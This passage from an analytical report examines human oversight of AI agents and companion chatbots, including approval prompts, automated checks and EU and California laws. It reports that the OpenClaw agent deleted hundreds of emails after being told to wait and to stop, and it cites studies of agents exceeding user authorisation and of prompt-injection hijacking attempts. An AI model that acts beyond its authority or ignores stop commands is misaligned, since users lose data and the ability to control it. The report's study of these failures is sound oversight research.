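With the invented utilities used earlier for LookOut, asking was best when the probability that the user wanted help was between 0.33 and 0.75. This assumed she would read an unwanted question and say no, an outcome worth 0.6 to her, compared with 0 for an unwanted action.

Now suppose that users refuse only 13.6% of unwanted actions, like Anthropic's testers, and approve the rest. The value of asking when the action is unwanted falls to

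0.136 × 0.6 + 0.864 × 0 ≈ 0.08

Asking is then better than doing nothing only when the probability p that the user wants the action is above 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.4), or about 0.64. But acting without asking is better than asking whenever p is above 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.2), or about 0.29, so asking is never the best option.

The utilities in this table are illustrative. The last row adds a check that blocks 89% of unwanted actions and 0.4% of wanted ones. A blocked action counts as doing nothing.

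| Option | Action wanted | Action unwanted | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Ask an attentive user | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Ask an inattentive user | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Act if the check allows it | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Prompting these users would not be worthwhile even when an unwanted action would do enormous damage, because they would still approve 86% of such actions. Whenever acting was too risky, doing nothing would be better than asking. For asking ever to be the best option, users must refuse a minimum share of unwanted actions. As the possible damage grows, that minimum falls from the 44% calculated earlier, but never below a third.

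The check's row is probably too favourable. Its 89% comes from clearly dangerous commands, but many actions are unwanted for reasons only the user knows, and an attentive user could recognise those. The calculation therefore supports asking users rarely enough that they still read the question, as well as replacing the question with a check.

### An instruction that the agent forgot

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails anyway. Screenshots described by Willison (2026) show that she asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then told it to stop three times in the next three minutes while it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The agent deleted hundreds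 of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to Goldman (2026) in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more. Her instruction existed only in the conversation, so when compaction removed it, nothing required the agent to wait.

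Claude Code has a milder form of the same weakness. If a user says "don't push" (send code to the shared server), the check blocks pushes even where its ordinary rules would allow them. But Anthropic warns that compaction can remove this limit too, because the check rereads it from the conversation each time. For a guarantee, the company recommends a deny rule, which is a setting stored outside the conversation that blocks matching actions in every mode.

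Many limits are hard to turn into such a rule. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security instructions that developers had written into standing instruction files for Claude Code. An automated classifier estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and the researchers' own labels suggest that even this is too high. A deny rule can block a particular command or file, but it cannot inspect content, so it cannot enforce an instruction like "never commit secrets". Users therefore depend on a model to interpret what they meant by many of their instructions.

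### Agents that exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents go beyond what a user has authorised. In one example, which closely resembles Yue's case, a user asks for suggestions about which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some promotional emails itself. Nothing important is lost, but the user had not allowed the agent to delete anything.

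The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. They ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. A simulated user answered questions but did not volunteer where the limits were. Nothing in the software blocked the forbidden actions, and the agent could always complete the task without them.

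Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and software, and more reasoning did not change it overall. Agents overstepped about as often when the action would do direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%, p = 0.12). In matched tasks, they overstepped more under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

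Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what she authorised. They built the tasks around known failures and added pressures that invite overstepping, so the rate in everyday work could be much lower. It could also be higher, because they counted only the oversteps they had defined in advance and their tasks were short.

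Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The difference remained after adjustment for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the type of task. This is still a correlation, because the agents chose when to ask, and those that asked may have been more careful in other ways. The simulated user also read every question and refused anything out of bounds, which Anthropic's testers mostly did not do.

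This finding is in tension with auto mode, which encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A question such as "Should I delete these or only list them?" differs from a prompt to approve a shell command, because it concerns what the user wants and she can answer it without technical knowledge. A product could remove most command prompts and keep such questions. The check also mainly targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or reach outside the user's own environment, so it may let through many oversteps that do no obvious harm. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, over a third of all oversteps came from tasks where overstepping did no obvious harm.

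### Automated reviewers at OpenAI and Cursor

Other companies have adopted similar designs. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes an Auto-review mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that leaves final approval of actions beyond Codex's set limits to a separate reviewer agent. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also has a feature called Auto-review, which is now the default for new users.

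Cursor's reviewer differs from Anthropic's mainly in what it can read. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's can open project files before deciding, because the safety of a command that runs a script depends on what the script contains. That would help with the innocent-looking script that fooled most players of the browser game. But the reviewer may also read misleading text planted in those files. Anthropic reduced this risk by keeping such material from its check.

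Cursor's reviewer, like Claude Code's, first sends a blocked action back to the agent with an explanation. It blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. These figures show how rarely the system interrupts the user, but Gomes and McPeak don't report how often it misses dangerous actions, so we can't compare its accuracy with that of Anthropic's check.

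The one direct comparison with Codex comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read and made 720 attempts to hijack them. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without these checks, the success rates were 0.09% against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all of the Claude models' advantage therefore came from the models themselves. OpenAI's reviewer seems to have blocked about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and OpenAI has since released a newer version.

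### What people still oversee

When an automated check approves individual actions, people can still set limits beforehand, interrupt the agent while it works and review the result. Experienced users of Claude Code had moved in this direction before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

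Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is reasonable, but it could also be that users who approve each step interrupt less because they can stop the agent by refusing a prompt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. An interruption does not always mean that someone has caught an error. Users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study didn't measure how many errors users missed.

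Experienced users had also spent many sessions approving commands one by one before they stopped doing so, which probably taught some of them what the agent tends to get wrong. New users now start in auto mode without that practice, and nobody has yet tested whether they learn when to interrupt.

As described earlier, people who review an agent's results sometimes approve code they don't fully understand and overlook errors in its answers. Programmers can also rely on tests and version control, which is why Anthropic lets the agent edit project files without a check, but these tools can't undo an email the agent has sent to the wrong person.

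This matters for the October extension because the extension brings automatic approval to people who don't write code. Anthropic had by then merged its chat app with Cowork, its agent for general tasks, and it promises users in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* that "You keep the final say". But the published comparisons with human review cover only Claude Code, so they don't show whether a check that works on shell commands also recognises an email the user would not have sent.

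In its February study, Anthropic argued against requiring people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It preferred to ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. The evidence on inattentive approval supports Anthropic's objection to mandatory approval. Its preferred test is demanding, and Yue's agent failed it even though she was watching, understood what was wrong and told it to stop within a minute or so.

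## Laws that prescribe interface features

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. This standard resembles Anthropic's preferred test, which is whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The article mostly leaves the choice of interface to the companies, whereas California's laws on companion chatbots prescribe specific messages, default settings and time limits.

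### Five abilities in Article 14

High-risk systems include AI that grades students or ranks job applicants. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, their design must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider, usually the developer, either builds oversight measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

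- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

These duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

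The article protects few of the users described in earlier sections. In *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains that the Act does not require private end users to conduct oversight. She adds that it specifies little about technical design. Someone who talks to Replika at home, or lets an agent sort her own inbox, therefore generally has to rely on other laws.

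None of the five duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems on the market before the new dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an unmodified hiring tool released in November 2027 without Article 14 ever applying to it.

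### How the duties compare with the experiments

The first duty, to understand a system's limitations, is harder to meet than it may seem. Even with plots, practice and feedback, people in the bike-rental experiment missed most of the model's weak spots.

The duty on automation bias requires awareness of the bias, not less reliance on wrong output. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also points out that responsibility for reducing the bias is divided unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider can add a warning to the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases an employee must review in an hour. The Omnibus has softened a related duty on training. Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

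None of the experiments described earlier tested a lesson about automation bias on its own, but some came close. Players of the browser game were looking for dangerous commands and caught most of them, but they also blocked safe ones. In the AI Watchdog experiment, warnings made people less compliant, but most still did not flag the manipulation. Awareness may therefore make people more cautious without improving their discernment. Awareness may also fade, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

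A company might add explanations to meet the duty on interpretation, but this could make oversight worse. In the loan experiment, explanations made people much less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI gave wrong advice. Those participants could always override the AI, as the fourth duty requires.

The stop button addresses a real failure, since Summer Yue could not stop her email agent from her phone. But stopping a system is not always safe. The Dagstuhl participants asked whether a self-driving car can always reach a safe state, and what a "safe state" means for a hiring system that does not work in real time. Stopping a hiring system after it has rejected 500 applicants does not reverse those rejections.

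Requiring two people to confirm an identification helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of false matches. If they tend to make mistakes on the same misleading photographs, both will confirm close to 40%.

A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* raised the broader objection that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once a human is checking. Article 14 partly addresses this by presenting oversight as a way to reduce risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements. The Dagstuhl participants likewise called it the last layer of protection. A company could still treat having a reviewer as proof that oversight works.

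### What SB 243 requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, game characters limited to the game, and simple voice assistants. A general chatbot could fall under this definition even if its maker never markets it as a companion.

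For adults, the operator must give a "clear and conspicuous notification" that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. So someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI friend may never see a notice. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

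If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI. By default, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must also remind the user that the chatbot is not human and to take a break. The operator doesn't have to show this reminder to a teenager who chats for two and a half hours every evening.

Anyone who suffers "injury in fact", meaning a real and specific harm, because of a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. But they would have to show that the violation caused the injury, which may be difficult when the violation is a missing notice.

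An earlier draft contained two general rules that are not in the final law. According to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 version, operators would have had to make a disclosure before any interaction began and every three hours after that. They would also have had to take reasonable steps against strategies that manipulate users emotionally to keep them engaged. Route Fifty's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* (2025) reports that a technology industry association dropped its opposition after the bill changed, while two advocacy groups, Tech Oversight and Common Sense Media, turned to a stricter bill. Newsom vetoed that bill but promised to build on SB 243.

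### Adam's Law and its time limits

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) that OpenAI supported the law. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), replaces SB 243's special duties towards known minors with broader ones.

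| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Children covered | Users the operator knows are minors | Users under 18, identified by an age check |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | At least every three hours | Periodically during long interactions |
| Breaks | Reminder at least every three hours | Usage reminders, and default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day |
| Memory of past conversations | No rule | Off by default, with exceptions from age 16 |
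| Push notifications | No rule | Off by default |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | A child who suffers actual harm, a parent on the child's behalf, or certain public prosecutors |

Only a parent can change the default settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming to have feelings, simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the protections for children to everyone.

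The new interface duties begin on 1 July 2027. But the section that deletes the old reminder requirement has no separate start date, and most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they are enacted. If that rule applies here, operators will have no legal duty for the first half of 2027 to remind minors to take breaks.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) records objections to a June draft. Industry groups called its requirements too prescriptive and burdensome, and one argued they would cost startups disproportionately. Some child-safety groups wanted stronger protections. Newsom signed a related social media law the same day that requires companies either to remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or to exclude those users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that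 this law defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to a ban. Adam's Law also leaves operators free to exclude children.

### Reminders and lonely users

A reminder that a chatbot is AI can correct a user who thinks it is human, but many people become attached to a companion they know is AI. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI, and their distress at parting still rose over the month. Guingrich and Graziano's account implies that reminders might still weaken a companion's influence by making it seem less human, but a user may accept that it is software and still feel that it understands her.

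A weaker bond could harm an isolated user as well as protect them. Companions seem to relieve loneliness largely by making people feel heard, and a reminder during a painful conversation might spoil that feeling. It might also prompt the user to call a friend. None of the companion trials described earlier varied reminders, so they cannot show which effect is larger. A trial could randomly assign lonely users to frequent reminders, one reminder at the start, or none, then record their mood and their contact with other people.

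The restrictions on what a companion may say have better evidence behind them than the reminders do. The farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues supports the rule against discouraging breaks. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some support to the rule against claims of feeling, although it did not isolate such claims. Adam's Law also restricts excessive praise. The committee's analysis cites a study by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with a flattering AI also made participants less willing to repair personal conflicts.

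The evidence for the other defaults is weaker. Memory had no measurable effect on psychosocial health in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and a two-hour limit may not reduce loneliness if loneliness causes heavy use. The companion trials studied adults, and children may respond differently.

### Twelve experts who graded instead of overseeing

A regulator can easily check whether a screen has a stop button or a reminder, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective.

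*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a study by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, illustrates the difficulty. Twelve people with grading experience oversaw an AI system that had marked students' answers in psychology or computer science. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. The researchers told them that university rules required a human to check the grades, and gave them the students' answers, the AI's points and a sample solution.

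Most participants started regrading every answer, then found they could not finish. Several felt bored, tired or useless. One said the format of the answers had drawn them back into old grading habits. The participants had access to everything and could change any grade, but the materials did not help them decide where to look.

The participants then sketched better interfaces on paper. All four groups' designs let users sort or filter the answers, for example to find borderline cases or those where the AI was least confident. Two groups left out the accept button for individual answers and kept only a button to finish the whole task, so that users would not feel obliged to judge every grade. This could leave users more attention for difficult cases. But any grade that nobody opens is then accepted by default, and the record may not show which grades a person checked.

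Faas and colleagues used a theory of what makes work satisfying to turn the results into twelve design considerations. For instance, an interface should make the overseer's role clear, show the effect of her corrections and let her choose the order of work. Some of these aims can conflict with accuracy. One group wanted to discuss grades with a chatbot that had a human-like name and appearance, which the researchers warn may increase bias. The researchers did not test whether any of the sketches helped people catch more errors.

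### Testing an interface with planted errors

The Dagstuhl participants proposed comparing interfaces by how well people detect and override wrong outputs, how long they take, and how the system performs with and without oversight. These measures could be matched to Article 14 as follows.

| Duty | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand limitations and monitor | Can overseers predict where the system will fail, and do they notice planted anomalies? |
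| Remain aware of automation bias | How often do they accept wrong outputs, early and late in a shift? |
| Interpret output | Can they explain what a score or warning means for a particular case? |
| Override | How often do they reverse wrong outputs, and how often right ones? |
| Stop | How long does a halt take, and what has the system left unfinished? |

Such a test needs many errors. Suppose people catch 40% of wrong outputs with one interface and 60% with another. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of planted errors per interface is roughly

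n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

This assumes that judgments are independent, so a test in which each person judges many outputs would need more. The comparison of Magentic-UI's displays included only 24 wrong answers per display.

Errors in the test also need to be rare, because people watch more closely when they expect many. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a test with 94 errors needs 9,400 outputs per interface. Reviewing them at the pace of the grading study would take about 39 hours, which a regulator could divide among several overseers. These should be people who do the job, with their normal workload, rather than the developer's own staff, who may know where the system tends to fail.

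The regulator would still have to decide how many missed errors to allow. The Dagstuhl participants concluded that legal criteria alone cannot settle this, since any threshold for sufficient oversight involves a value judgment. Adam's Law sets a more modest test. By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must check that representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features. A company could pass if every parent found the time limit, even if most then switched it off.
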